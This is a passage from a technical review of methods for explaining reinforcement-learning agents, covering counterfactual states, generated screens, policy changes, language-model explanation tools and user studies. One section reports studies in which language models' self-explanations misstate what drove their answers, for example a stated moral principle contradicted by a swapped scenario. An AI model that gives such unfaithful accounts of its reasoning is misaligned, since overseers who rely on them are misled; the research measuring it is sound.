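If the foil is a second trained agent, its own policy supplies the alternative sequence of actions. Gajcin and colleagues find states in which two agents choose differently, let each follow its own policy for several steps and compare where they end up. They keep a disagreement only if both agents are confident, value the starting state about equally and are about equally satisfied with their final states. This filtering is meant to separate differences in preference from differences in skill. In their driving task, a cautious car may merge behind another vehicle while a faster one merges in front, and both perform the task well. Like the outcome clips, this comparison relies on a simulator to generate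 the states that follow.

Showing untaken paths has also spread to other kinds of agents. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) studied 48 people doing data analysis with an AI agent and found that they over-relied on the agent less often when they could see alternatives it had not pursued.

### The same day or an average day?

A side-by-side comparison can mislead if luck differs between the two sides. If another driver happens to brake in only one half of a clip, a viewer may blame the agent's lane change for a difference it did not cause. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) makes this point about *world models*, which learn to predict how an environment responds to actions. Two simulated futures can both be plausible and still fail as a contrast if hidden background factors differ between them.

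*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that even a perfect model of observed transitions doesn't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. For example, suppose an agent opens one of two doors after a hidden coin toss. In one world, both doors give a reward on heads. In another, the left door gives a reward on heads and the right door on tails. Each door gives a reward half the time in both worlds, so an agent that opens one door per toss can never tell the worlds apart. But if the left door has just given a reward, the right door would also have given one in the first world and not in the second.

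The paper estimates the luck from the actual outcome and applies it to the alternative. Suppose a model predicts that, averaged over all currents, a boat will end up 2 metres east on its present heading and 5 metres east on another. If the boat actually ends up 3 metres east, the current pushed it 1 metre further than average, so the other heading would have taken it 6 metres east. This assumes that changing heading has roughly the same effect in every current. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) uses such models to train agents, by comparing the reward an agent received with the reward another action would have brought under the same luck.

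Which version to show depends on the question. The boat's agent could not know the current in advance, so it could only choose a heading based on averages, and an explanation of that choice should compare 2 with 5. Someone investigating a collision on a particular day wants to know whether the other heading would have avoided it. The 6 is more useful for that, even though it played no part in the agent's choice.

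## What would have to be different for the agent to act otherwise?

Another way to explain an agent's choice is to change the state until the agent chooses differently on its own, instead of simulating a rejected action in the original state. Taking down the sign is enough to change the cleaning robot's left turn on a wet day. "Starting tile, sign down" is then a *counterfactual state*, and the explanation is how it differs from the actual state.

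The idea comes from software that makes single predictions, such as whether to approve a loan. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, list what researchers ask of such an explanation. The altered input should produce the wanted result (*validity*), stay close to the original (*proximity*), change few features (*sparsity*) and look like something that could really occur. These aims conflict, so many methods minimise a weighted sum, roughly of this form:

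L(s′) = miss(s′, a′) + k · d(s, s′) + λ · u(s′)

Here s is the actual state, s′ the altered one and a′ the desired action. The first term is large if the agent is unlikely to take a′ in s′, d is the distance between the two states, and u measures how unrealistic s′ is. If the weight k is too large, the search stays at the original state and the action never changes. If k is too small, the search can return a state that has little in common with the original.

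Realism is harder to define for an agent than for loan software, because the software is trained on real applications and an agent has no such training set. Researchers can collect states by running the agent's policy, but then any state the agent avoids will look unrealistic, even if the rules allow it.

### Checking every neighbour

When a state has only a few features, an exact search is possible. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) measures the distance between two states by adding up the steps between numerical features, such as coordinates, and counting 1 for every changed category, such as a colour. The search starts at the actual state and queries the policy in every state one step away. It then continues to the neighbours of each state where the action is unchanged. The connected states with the same action form the *robustness region*, and the nearest states with a different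 action are the *minimal counterfactuals*. The search can't miss a minimal counterfactual, because every earlier state on a shortest path to it is closer to the start and so must still have the original action.

Suppose we describe the cleaning robot's state by column, row and sign. The starting tile with the sign up is the only state in its robustness region, and it has three minimal counterfactuals. The robot would go right if the sign were down, and up if it were one tile to the left or right. All three are correct, but only the one about the sign helps someone who asks why the robot went left rather than right.

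Elashkin and Grumberg applied the method to a simulated taxi at three stages of training. In one state, the taxi was at the passenger's location. The untrained agent tried to drive into a wall, and its robustness region contained nine states with no obvious connection. The half-trained and fully trained agents both picked up the passenger, and their regions had three states, which differed only in the passenger's destination. In another state, where the taxi still had to reach the passenger, the half-trained agent drove the wrong way and had a region of one state, while the fully trained agent drove the right way and had a region of 125.

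A small region therefore meant precision in the first case and confusion in the second, and its size is informative only to someone who knows how widely the action should apply. In a different grid task, the researchers took a region of just two states as a sign that the policy lacked confidence. That goes too far, because the program records only which action the agent takes, not how strongly the agent prefers it.

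The method's answers are exact, but they depend on how the user describes the state. If we record the robot's tile as a name instead of a column and a row, every other tile is one change away. Moving the robot to the top left tile, where it also goes right, then counts as no bigger a change than removing the sign. The search is slow when regions are large, so one version stops once it has found the nearest counterfactuals.

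### Close in features, far away in play

The distance between two descriptions can differ greatly from the number of moves between two states. These are the three nearest states in which the robot would go right, again using column, row and sign:

| Altered state | Distance in features | Moves to get there |
|---|---|---|
| Starting tile, sign down | 1 | Impossible |
| Top middle tile, sign up | 2 | 4 |
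| Top left tile, sign up | 3 | 3 |

The nearest state is unreachable because the robot can't take down a sign. The top middle tile is only two rows up, but the pillar is in the way, so the robot has to reach it through the top left tile.

In an example from chess, Gajcin and Dusparic asked in what position a move from c4 to c8 would be best. An existing search method returned a board that looked much like the original but could not be reached from it by legal moves. They conclude that the explanation is not useful to a player, who cannot follow it as advice.

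In *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023), they therefore search for a sequence of actions that leads from the actual state to one where the agent would take the wanted action. Their program builds a tree of possible futures and scores each sequence by three costs:

- *Reachability* is the number of actions in the sequence.
- *Fidelity* is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose those actions itself.
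- *Stochastic certainty* is 1 minus the probability that the sequence ends in a state where the agent takes the wanted action, since chance events may interfere on the way.

(The paper's formula for estimating the last cost from simulations omits the "1 minus", which would favour unreliable sequences. This is presumably a misprint.)

The fidelity cost is included because a reachable state can still give a false picture of the agent. Suppose an agent can open a door with either a red or a blue key and prefers the blue one. "It would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key" may be true, but the agent would normally pick up the blue key. The probability of the agent's actions is calculated by applying the softmax function to the Q-values, which suits an agent that chooses at random in those proportions. For the robot's three moves to the top left tile, this gives 0.68, although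 a greedy robot is certain to make them.

The top left tile is a good answer by all three standards because it is three moves away, the robot is going there anyway, and the robot will certainly go right when it arrives. But knowing that the robot would go right there doesn't explain why it went left at the start. We learn what that decision depended on from the unreachable state, where the sign is down.

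The disagreement over reachability is about the purpose of the explanation. Gajcin and Dusparic cite a distinction from psychology between a *counterfactual* ("had your income been higher, you would have got the loan") and a *prefactual* ("if you raise your income, you will get it"). Reachability matters for a prefactual, because nobody can act on impossible advice, but it seems to be the wrong requirement for a counterfactual. Elashkin and Grumberg deliberately allow unreachable states because they want to probe the policy's logic. Still, Gajcin and Dusparic report that people predicted agents' behaviour better with RACCER's explanations than with those of a method that ignores reachability, so reachable examples may be a good way to learn what an agent usually does.

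### Redrawing the screen

A video game screen has too many possible states to check one by one, and most changes to its pixels produce nonsense. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes neural networks trained to redraw Atari screens. An *encoder* compresses the screen into a short code, and a *discriminator* predicts the agent's action from that code. The encoder is trained to make this prediction as uncertain as possible, so the code comes to omit information that reveals the action. A *generator* learns to redraw the screen from the code and the agent's action probabilities. To alter a screen, the researchers keep its code and give the generator different probabilities.

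Arbitrary probabilities produced unrealistic screens, so the researchers search for ones the agent might really output. They take the activity in the agent's last hidden layer and compress it with a further network into a small vector, z₀. They then look for a nearby vector z that minimises

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z, a′))

where π(z, a′) is the probability of the wanted action. The first term keeps z close to the original, and the second falls as the wanted action becomes more likely. People gave the altered screens an average realism rating of 4.00, compared with 4.97 for real ones.

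The main test used two agents trained to play Space Invaders, one of which could not see its own laser cannon. Sixty people took part, and some of them saw altered screens. Among those who did, the share who correctly identified the flawed agent rose from 57% to 90%, and 60% could say what was wrong with it. A baseline explanation, which showed the most similar real screen where the agent had acted differently, worked less well. Real screens usually differ in many ways, including the position of the cannon, so they can suggest that the agent responds to something it cannot see.

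Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, point out a weakness in this method. Nothing in the generator's training directly requires the agent to take the wanted action when it sees the new screen. They treat the task as image translation, like the software that turns photographs of horses into zebras while leaving the background alone. All the screens on which the agent goes left form one category, all those on which it goes right form another, and a generator learns to translate between them. Its training has three aims:

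1. The new screen should look real to a discriminator.
2. The discriminator, which also learns to predict the agent's action from a screen, should predict the wanted action.
3. Translating the new screen back to the original action should restore the original screen, which discourages unnecessary changes.

The researchers then gave the altered screens to the agents and counted how often each agent took the wanted action. They also measured how many pixel values stayed exactly the same.

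| Agent | Wanted action, GANterfactual-RL | Wanted action, Olson and colleagues | Pixels unchanged, GANterfactual-RL | Pixels unchanged, Olson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, hunts blue ghosts | 59% | 28% | 73% | 33% |
| Pac-Man, eats power pills | 49% | 20% | 70% | 32% |
| Pac-Man, avoids ghosts | 46% | 20% | 45% | 32% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% | 97% | 89% |
| Space Invaders, can't see cannon | 53% | 17% | 96% | 94% |

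The new method is clearly better, but it still fails about half the time for most of the agents. The older method's figures are close to chance, which is about one in five for Pac-Man, with five actions, and one in six for Space Invaders, with six. A third measure, the average change in pixel brightness, hardly separates the methods. Both score above 0.99 out of 1, because even deleting a ghost changes only a small part of the screen.

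To prepare the training screens, the researchers let the agent make random moves a fifth of the time to reach more varied states, removed duplicates and balanced the number of screens per action. Without these steps, the success rate for the ghost-hunting agent fell from 59% to 45%.

The remaining failures probably occur partly because the generator gets feedback only from the discriminator's imitation of the agent, not from the agent itself. A screen can therefore produce the intended action in the imitation without changing the agent's action.

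The older method helped many people find the blind agent even though its screens rarely produced the wanted action. Huber and colleagues explain that viewers only had to notice that the cannon never changed while other objects did. The encoder's code preserves whatever is irrelevant to the action, so it preserves the cannon of an agent that can't see it. GANterfactual-RL also left the cannon unchanged for the blind agent and altered it for the normal one. To understand a strategy, however, a viewer has to know how an object must change, which requires valid altered screens.

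### What one altered screen proves

In an example from Huber and colleagues, Pac-Man does not take the shortest way to a pill in the top right corner. On an altered screen where a ghost is missing, the agent goes right. They conclude that the agent is afraid of the ghost. If the agent really goes right on that screen, something in the difference between the two screens must change its action. But the reason may not be fear, since an agent that was chasing the ghost might also change course if the ghost vanished.

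A single pair of screens also doesn't show which difference changed the agent's action, because the generator can add accidental changes. In the screens made by Olson and colleagues, shots sometimes disappeared, and one screen showed two submarines where the game has one. A viewer who doesn't know these changes are accidental could easily mistake them for the reason the agent acted differently.

The demand for realism can create this problem. If a generator redraws photographs of the cleaning robot's floor, and the sign and the puddle always appear together in its training pictures, a realistic picture of the robot going right will leave out both. The robot would in fact go right there, but someone comparing the two photographs could think the reason is the missing puddle rather than the missing sign.

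A simple check is to undo the changes one at a time and query the policy again. For the robot, only putting the sign back restores the left turn. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a similar step in "growing spheres", a method for ordinary prediction models. After finding an altered input that changes the prediction, the method resets features to their original values, starting with the smallest changes, for as long as the prediction stays different from the original. When the input is a game screen, the game can redraw it after each change is undone to avoid unrealistic images, as in the interventions used to test saliency maps.

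In the Atari tests, the agents receive the last four screens so that they can detect motion, but the generator produces only one. Huber and colleagues stacked the altered screen four times to query the agent. This also removed all motion from the input, a change that a viewer of the single picture cannot see. The missing motion could explain some of the changes in action. Querying the agent with the original screen stacked four times would provide a control.

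Some reasons for an action are not in the state. Gajcin and Dusparic imagine a self-driving taxi that takes a detour to collect a second passenger. The taxi could explain the detour to the first passenger by saying, "If my goal had been to deliver you first, I would have taken the shorter route." A counterfactual about the roads or the traffic would not explain it. Gajcin and Dusparic propose that explanations should also be able to vary the agent's goals, its priorities among objectives such as speed and safety, unexpected events, and the social rules it has to follow.

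### Better understanding, lower satisfaction

Huber and colleagues tested whether altered screens help people understand strategies as well as find defects. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. The first received the game's normal rewards, which are highest for eating blue ghosts. The second earned points only for power pills, and the third earned a point for every step it survived.

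They recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into three groups. Everyone saw five important game states for each agent, with the action it took. One group saw nothing else. The other two could also move a slider that gradually turned each state into an altered one, made by either the older method or GANterfactual-RL. Participants then picked up to two objects that mattered most to the agent's strategy. They got a point for each agent if they chose the right object and no wrong ones. (Pac-Man himself didn't count either way.)

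| | No altered screens | Olson and colleagues | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants after exclusions | 30 | 28 | 23 |
| Average score out of 3 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.65 |

The GANterfactual-RL group did significantly better than the group without altered screens (p = 0.001) and the group with the older method (p = 0.038). The researchers had expected the older method to mislead people and make them do worse than the group without altered screens. Its group scored higher instead, which they take as evidence that the method helped. However, they tested only for harm. A test for benefit would give a p-value of about 0.05, so this benefit is uncertain.

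The exclusions also weaken the comparison. The researchers removed people who never looked at an altered screen, gave nonsensical answers or finished much too quickly. The first rule could not apply to the group without altered screens, which lost nobody, while the GANterfactual-RL group lost seven of its 30 members. The 23 who stayed may have been more careful than average, but the gain is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

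In the second task, participants saw the agents in pairs and chose which one should play for them, first to score more points and then to survive longer. Neither kind of altered screen made a significant difference. Huber and colleagues suggest that this task requires people to know both an agent's strategy and which strategy suits the game. The survival agent lasted about 6,490 steps on average and scored 944 points, while the ghost-hunting agent lasted 708 steps and scored 2,036. Many people assume instead that an agent that lives longer will score more.

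Participants also rated their satisfaction with the explanations on a five-point scale. After the first task, the group without altered screens averaged 3.77 and the group with the older method 3.20, a significant difference. The researchers had predicted that GANterfactual-RL would raise satisfaction, but the ratings clearly went the other way (p = 0.996 for the prediction). The people who understood the agents best were therefore less satisfied than those who understood them least. Some participants complained about visual artefacts, and interpreting the screens also takes effort.

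Each altered screen was labeled with the action the agent would supposedly take there. If the screens in the study were typical, about half of these labels in the GANterfactual-RL group were wrong. Participants still learned something about the strategies, perhaps because they looked for patterns across several screens. The study is therefore better evidence that a set of examples is useful than that any single example is.

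### Twelve changes at once

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) compared both approaches on a more practical task, in which a simulated agent moves bicycles between five stations of a hire scheme modelled on New York's. The agent observes 38 features, such as the weather and the number of bicycles at each station. The researchers adapted GANterfactual-RL to work with numbers instead of images, and compared it with RACCER and two newer variants. RACCER-Advance looks for future actions that would lead to a different decision, and RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and looks for different past actions. The researchers tested the methods on 100 states in which the choice of action mattered a great deal.

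| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible states | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Features changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
| Time per explanation | under 0.001 s | 191 s | 35 s | 71 s |

GANterfactual-RL also needed about 16 hours of training beforehand. Almost a fifth of the states it generated broke one of three basic rules, for instance by putting more bicycles at a station than it can hold. The RACCER variants can't break these rules, because they only visit states that the simulator produces.

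Even the best result is far from a minimal change. RACCER altered about 12 of the 38 features (31%), and GANterfactual-RL altered about 26. A person who sees a dozen numbers change still doesn't know which of them changed the decision. Reachability contributes to this, because other parts of the system also change while the agent moves to a new state. The test was also lenient, because any different action counted as a success, even moving nine bicycles instead of ten. The researchers did not test the explanations on people.

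### Changing the policy instead of the state

A designer may want to know how the agent itself would have to differ. Deshmukh and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, ask what is the smallest change to a policy that would raise or lower its average return to a chosen level. Their method, COUNTERPOL, minimises

|J(π) − R| + k · KL(π₀ ‖ π)

where J(π) is the new policy's average return and R is the target. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original policy, π₀, and the new one, averaged over the states visited.

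Suppose the cleaning robot chooses its route at random on its starting tile and takes the better one 90% of the time, on both wet and dry days. If half of all days are wet, its average return is 5.8, and the maximum is 6. It could reach 5.9 in many ways, such as by no longer making mistakes on wet days and behaving as before on dry days, or the reverse. The smallest change by this measure is to take the better route 95% of the time on both kinds of day. The comparison shows where the policy has room to improve, but not why the robot makes mistakes.

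The distance term can stop the search before it reaches a remote target. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore replace π₀ with the current policy after every few updates and measure distance from there. The search can then reach the target, but the claim that the change is minimal is weaker, because many small steps can add up to a larger change than necessary. They also prove a connection to *trust-region* methods, a common way of training agents in small steps. If the target is the highest possible return, the two objectives are the same, so the explanation only shows what the agent would become with more training of that kind.

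Rachum and colleagues propose applying the same method to a habit instead of the return. They replace J(π) with their measure of the habit, such as how often a self-driving car speeds up when another car is close ahead. The answer might be that the car has to brake more in those situations but can otherwise drive as before. The search would also take less computation, because the measure depends only on the policy's action probabilities in a fixed set of situations and requires no simulated driving.

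That fixed set is also a weakness. In their example, the researchers measure the car's tendency to crash by its choices in six hand-picked situations. A new policy could score well by changing its behaviour almost only in those six, and still crash in others. The researchers note that several changes may be equally small, and that the search may find different ones depending on where it starts. They have not yet implemented this version.

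## What changes when a language model puts the explanation into words?

Users of the tools described so far have to know which one suits their question and how to read its output. Some systems now use a large language model, a program trained on text that can answer questions and write code, to choose the tool and interpret the output. In *TalkToAgent*, a person types a question about a trained agent and gets back a chart and a short paragraph.

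The agent in its tests controls four connected water tanks. It sets the voltages of two pumps to keep the two lower tanks at target levels, which change from time to time. The pumps' effects overlap, so correcting one level can disturb the other.

### From a question to a simulation

Five instances of a language model, GPT-4.1 by default, divide the work. A *coordinator* turns the question into a call to one of several functions. If the user asks which variables mattered, the function estimates a Shapley value for each variable. If the user asks what the agent is trying to achieve, a *coder* splits the reward function into named parts, and a simulator shows how much of each part the agent will collect and when. An *explainer* then writes up the result. The other two instances, an *evaluator* and a *debugger*, check and repair the coder's programs.

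"Why not" questions lead to one of three kinds of foil. A user could ask all three about the same 200 seconds, just after a target has changed:

- *A different action:* "Why don't we set pump 1 to 2.5 and pump 2 to 7.5?" The simulator holds those voltages for the whole period.
- *A different style:* "Why don't we get more conservative behaviour?" The coordinator turns the adjective into a number, α, and the software alters the agent's voltages by the formula a′ₜ = a′ₜ₋₁ + α(aₜ − a′ₜ₋₁), where a is the agent's voltage and a′ the altered one. If the agent jumps from 5 to 8 and stays there, an α of 0.3 gives 5.9, then 6.5, then 7.0. An α above 1 makes the behaviour more aggressive.
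- *A different policy:* "Why don't we use an on-off controller?" The coder writes a new program, which runs the pumps in the simulator.

The agent then takes over again, and the user sees both sets of water levels and rewards. In the on-off example, each pump switches between 8 and 1 depending on the error in the tank with the same number. According to the written answer, tank 1 fell well below its target, tank 2 overshot, and the reward was lower, all because of the aggressive switching.

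That may be the wrong cause. According to the system's answer to another question, the agent uses pump 1 mainly to correct tank 2, and pump 2 to correct tank 1. The on-off controller pairs them the other way round, so it might have failed because of the pairing. Testing an on-off controller with the pairs swapped would help settle this, but a user who reads only the paragraph has no reason to ask for that test.

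### Where errors enter, and who would notice

The first risk is that the system misreads the question. The researchers wrote 90 test questions and ran them ten times. GPT-4.1 chose the right kind of explanation 97.5% of the time when its instructions included a few examples and 96.6% when they didn't. For the smallest model tested, the figures were 88.7% and 85.0%. Most mistakes involved questions about style, such as "keep the same action", which another kind of foil could also have answered. GPT-4.1 also extracted the times and voltages correctly every time. Real users, who don't know the categories, will probably ask vaguer questions.

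A user can notice a misreading if the chart shows the voltages the simulator used. The choice of α is harder to check because no single number is the correct meaning of "conservative".

Writing the foil policy as code is riskier. The researchers requested ten policies in each of seven trials and allowed up to ten attempts per policy. The debugger greatly reduced the numbers of attempts and failures. Without it, the coder often repeated the same error.

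A program that runs but follows the wrong rule is more dangerous than one that crashes, because the user gets a wrong answer instead of none. The evaluator is supposed to catch such programs. In one case, it flagged an error because pump 2 had not gone to 1.5 when the level in tank 4 was above 0.7. But the paper lists a maximum level of 0.6, so the condition may never have arisen and the program may have been correct. The paper doesn't measure how often the evaluator approves a wrong program, so a "success" means only that the program passed this check. To find a mistake, a user would have to compare the plotted voltages with the rule they asked for.

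Errors in the simulator or the explanation tools are nearly impossible for a user to see. The supplement to *TalkToAgent* notes that its Shapley values differ slightly from the main paper's because of a bug fix in the code. The main conclusions stayed the same, but the paragraph written from the faulty values read as smoothly as one written from correct values.

When the language model summarises the numbers, it can add claims that they don't support. Asked about the agent's long-run aim, the system answered that the agent "sacrifices some control effort" to bring tank 2 closer to its target. The answer was based on simulated rewards, which played no part in the agent's choice, so it presents a forecast of rewards as the agent's intention.

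Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, tried three language models for putting explanations into words and found that the models "discarded a fraction of the information". They instead used a fixed template that produces sentences such as "f₁ is low AND f₂ is high".

Language models can also bring in outside information. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, used five models to turn Shapley values into letters explaining decisions such as a refused loan. The letters contained plausible but false statements. When the researchers gave the models attributes such as a person's sex or age, the letters to some groups became less informative or more negative, although the decision software had never used those attributes.

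The explainer in *TalkToAgent* receives a description of the tanks and an instruction to relate its answer to them. It can therefore write something true about the tanks that has no bearing on how the agent chose its voltages. A user can check a number against the chart, but an invented cause is much harder to spot. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) recommends a separate verification step for this reason. *TalkToAgent* has such a step for code but not for prose. Its researchers judged the explanations themselves rather than testing them on users.

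### When the agent is the language model

A language model can also explain its own answers. The evidence on these *self-explanations* is separate, because the same model makes the decision and explains it, and there is no chart to check the explanation against.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test whether a self-explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers. For example:

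1. A model reads a patient's profile, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains why.
2. The researchers pick a real record that differs in at most two features, such as age.
3. A second model, the *predictor*, sees the first answer and guesses what the first model will say about the new patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers, and the researchers score both guesses.

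The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. That is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, a normalized simulatability gain (NSG) of 34.7%.

The study covered 18 models, five predictors and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. On average, every model's explanations helped the predictors, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. The smallest Qwen 3 model had the lowest score, but another small model, Gemma 3 4B, had the highest, so bigger models don't always explain themselves better.

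An explanation might help predictors simply because it is sensible. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and the drop was between 1.7 and 4.3 points in all five families. They conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage seems real but small, since the other models had no access to how the original answer arose, yet their explanations gave predictors about nine tenths of the benefit.

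The gain also depends on the predictor. The two strongest predictors improved by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. Without explanations, all five too often predicted that the answer would change when it didn't, and part of the gain came from making this error less often.

Explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen 3 model and in roughly 6% to 9% for frontier models, including 7.7% for GPT-5.2. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The stated principle was plausible, but GPT-5.2 can't have based both choices on it.

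These rates may overstate the harm, because the predictors might have been wrong on some of the same questions without an explanation. Some models also answer inconsistently, which no explanation could help anyone predict. On the other hand, some results were worse than the averages. On moral dilemmas, explanations from every Gemma 3 model made predictions worse, with an NSG of −30% for the 12B version. The models had no obvious incentive to conceal their reasons in these tests, so the results may not apply to a model that has one.

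People gained less than the predictor models did. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) ran a similar test with 28 people and explanations by GPT-4. The participants' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance. Some people switched from a right guess to a wrong one because of a convincing detail that did not affect the model's answer.

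Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such tests can establish faithfulness. A model may give different answers to the same prompt, change its answer because of a comma, or decide differently because someone asked for an explanation. They also argue that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer. The advantage of self-explanations over explanations from other models is evidence against the strongest form of that argument, but models clearly misdescribe themselves at times. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) found cases in financial data where models reported that a feature had a positive effect on their answers when its measured effect was strongly negative. The paper suggests that the models inferred the effect from the feature's name.

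### Training a model to mention what changed its answer

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning to improve self-explanations. They insert something into a question, either a random word or a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and check whether the model's answer changes. The model then explains its new answer and receives the reward

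r = 1 if M = I, otherwise 0

where I records whether the insertion changed the answer and M whether the explanation mentions it. Half of the insertions change the answer and half don't, so always mentioning them earns no more than never mentioning them.

The researchers trained two models with 8 billion parameters. They measured the correlation between I and M (1 is perfect) on unseen questions from the two training datasets and on two new datasets.

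| Model | Insertion | Familiar datasets, before and after | New datasets, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Hint | 0.04, 0.66 | 0.01, 0.25 |
| Qwen3 | Hint | 0.06, 0.61 | 0.05, 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 | Random word | 0.05, 0.54 | −0.07, 0.07 |
| Qwen3 | Random word | 0.21, 0.40 | 0.07, 0.09 |

With hints, the method generalized well to new datasets for Qwen3 and partly for Llama, but almost nothing carried over with random words. Cheah and colleagues' statement that the method "generalizes well" is therefore only partly true.

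Training on one kind of insertion also barely helped with the other. The paper's text reports that Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training on random words, and suggests that it had learned a general rule about disclosure. In the results table, however, 0.178 is the score for training on hints and testing on random words. The score for training on random words and testing on hints is 0.057, so the evidence for a general rule is very weak.

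An explanation can also earn the full reward without saying that an added word affected the answer. In one example, adding the word "tutorially" to an answer option changed Llama's answer to "needed to make sure the directions were accurate". Llama explained that the speaker would go on "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a **tutorially** fashion". This explanation argued against Llama's own answer, but it earned the full reward because it contained the added word.

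The software that detects mentions can also miss paraphrases. Before training, the researchers recorded which insertions changed the model's answers, and they did not update these labels as the model changed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model's decisions moving towards the old labels. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which lowers the risk of a false mention but gives the reader less information.

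### What carries over to a game or control agent

The advantage of self-explanation doesn't carry over to control agents, because a language model that describes a pump controller is an outside observer. The error rates don't carry over either, because they come from yes-or-no questions about written profiles. The predictive test does, and may be easier to run on a control agent, since many policies always take the same action in the same state.

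Terra and colleagues test text explanations without a human or a second language model. Their software converts an explanation into rules, such as "when f₁ is low, take action a", and checks how often the rules match the agent's recorded actions. It also runs the rules in place of the agent to see how well they perform. This catches explanations that don't fit the agent's behaviour, but an explanation that fits could still give the wrong reason for it.

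*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of how simulated cars behaved in ten traffic scenarios. Its system, AXIS, lets a language model request up to ten rounds of simulation, for instance with one car removed, before it writes the explanation. Another language model, Claude 3.5, then rated the explanations and used them to pick a car's next action from four options. Without any explanation, it picked the correct action 53% of the time.

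| Explaining model | Rating out of 5, without and with AXIS | Next action correct, without and with AXIS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.86, 2.50 | 59%, 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.69, 3.49 | 59%, 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.81, 2.36 | 27%, 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.19, 3.15 | 59%, 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.33, 3.37 | 59%, 50% |

For the first three models, rating and accuracy moved in opposite directions. The accuracy figures have standard errors of about 10 points, so only Llama's gain is clear. The table also uses the best explanation from each series of rounds, chosen partly by its similarity to an expert's account, which a real user would not have.

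More simulations did not always produce better explanations. In one round, Llama's scores dropped after it removed a car it had not asked about before and based its explanation on that result alone. Even if each simulation is accurate, the explanation depends on which ones the language model runs and which it uses.

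## Do these explanations help people understand an agent?

In the AXIS traffic tests, explanations that a language model rated higher sometimes led it to make worse predictions. Studies of people have found similar gaps between ratings and usefulness, so whether an explanation helps depends on what readers need to use it for.

### Ratings, predictions, priorities and goals

Suppose a visitor reads an explanation of why the cleaning robot turned left. A researcher could ask the visitor to rate how well they understand the robot or to predict its next move. The researcher could also ask whether avoiding water or saving moves influences the robot's choices more, or which of several possible reward functions the designers used.

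*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) treats each kind of test as an answer to what it means to understand something. It summarizes the answer behind ratings as "If enough people feel that they understand, then they do." Prediction tests imply that understanding an agent means being able to predict its outputs.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings alone are not enough to evaluate explanations. Ratings measure people's opinions of an explanation, not whether it works for a particular purpose, and they can change with the choice of participants or the wording of a question. Yet researchers often call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing it for its intended audience and purpose. Gyevnar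 and Towers want studies to measure *actionability*, an explanation's ability to change what people do. They would still collect ratings, because comparing them with people's performance shows whether people hold strong but wrong beliefs about an agent.

Objective tasks have their own weaknesses. Predictions of an agent's next action are easy to check, but the action may also be easy to guess, and it reveals little about an agent that needs hundreds of actions to reach its goal. Asking about the goal solves that problem but requires training several agents with different rewards. Each task is also unfair for testing explanations that contain the answer. Counterfactual states, for instance, show people a change that would alter the agent's action, so the test shouldn't ask them to identify one. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that gets no explanation, to find out how much people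 can guess.

The choice of test situations matters too. A visitor who wrongly believes the robot saw the puddle will still predict its turns correctly on most days, because the sign and the puddle usually appear together. The test will expose the mistake only if it includes a day when just one of them is present.

### What ratings can miss

Studies still commonly use ratings and preferences as evidence that explanations help. *CausalXRL* (2026) concludes that its explanations were "highly effective" because participants agreed with statements saying, for example, that they were satisfied with them. In *From Actions to Words* (2026), Admoni, Hallak and colleagues report that 75.5% of participants preferred summaries written by a language model to demonstrations of the agent's behaviour. Such a result may predict which explanation people would choose to read, but not what they would learn from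 it.

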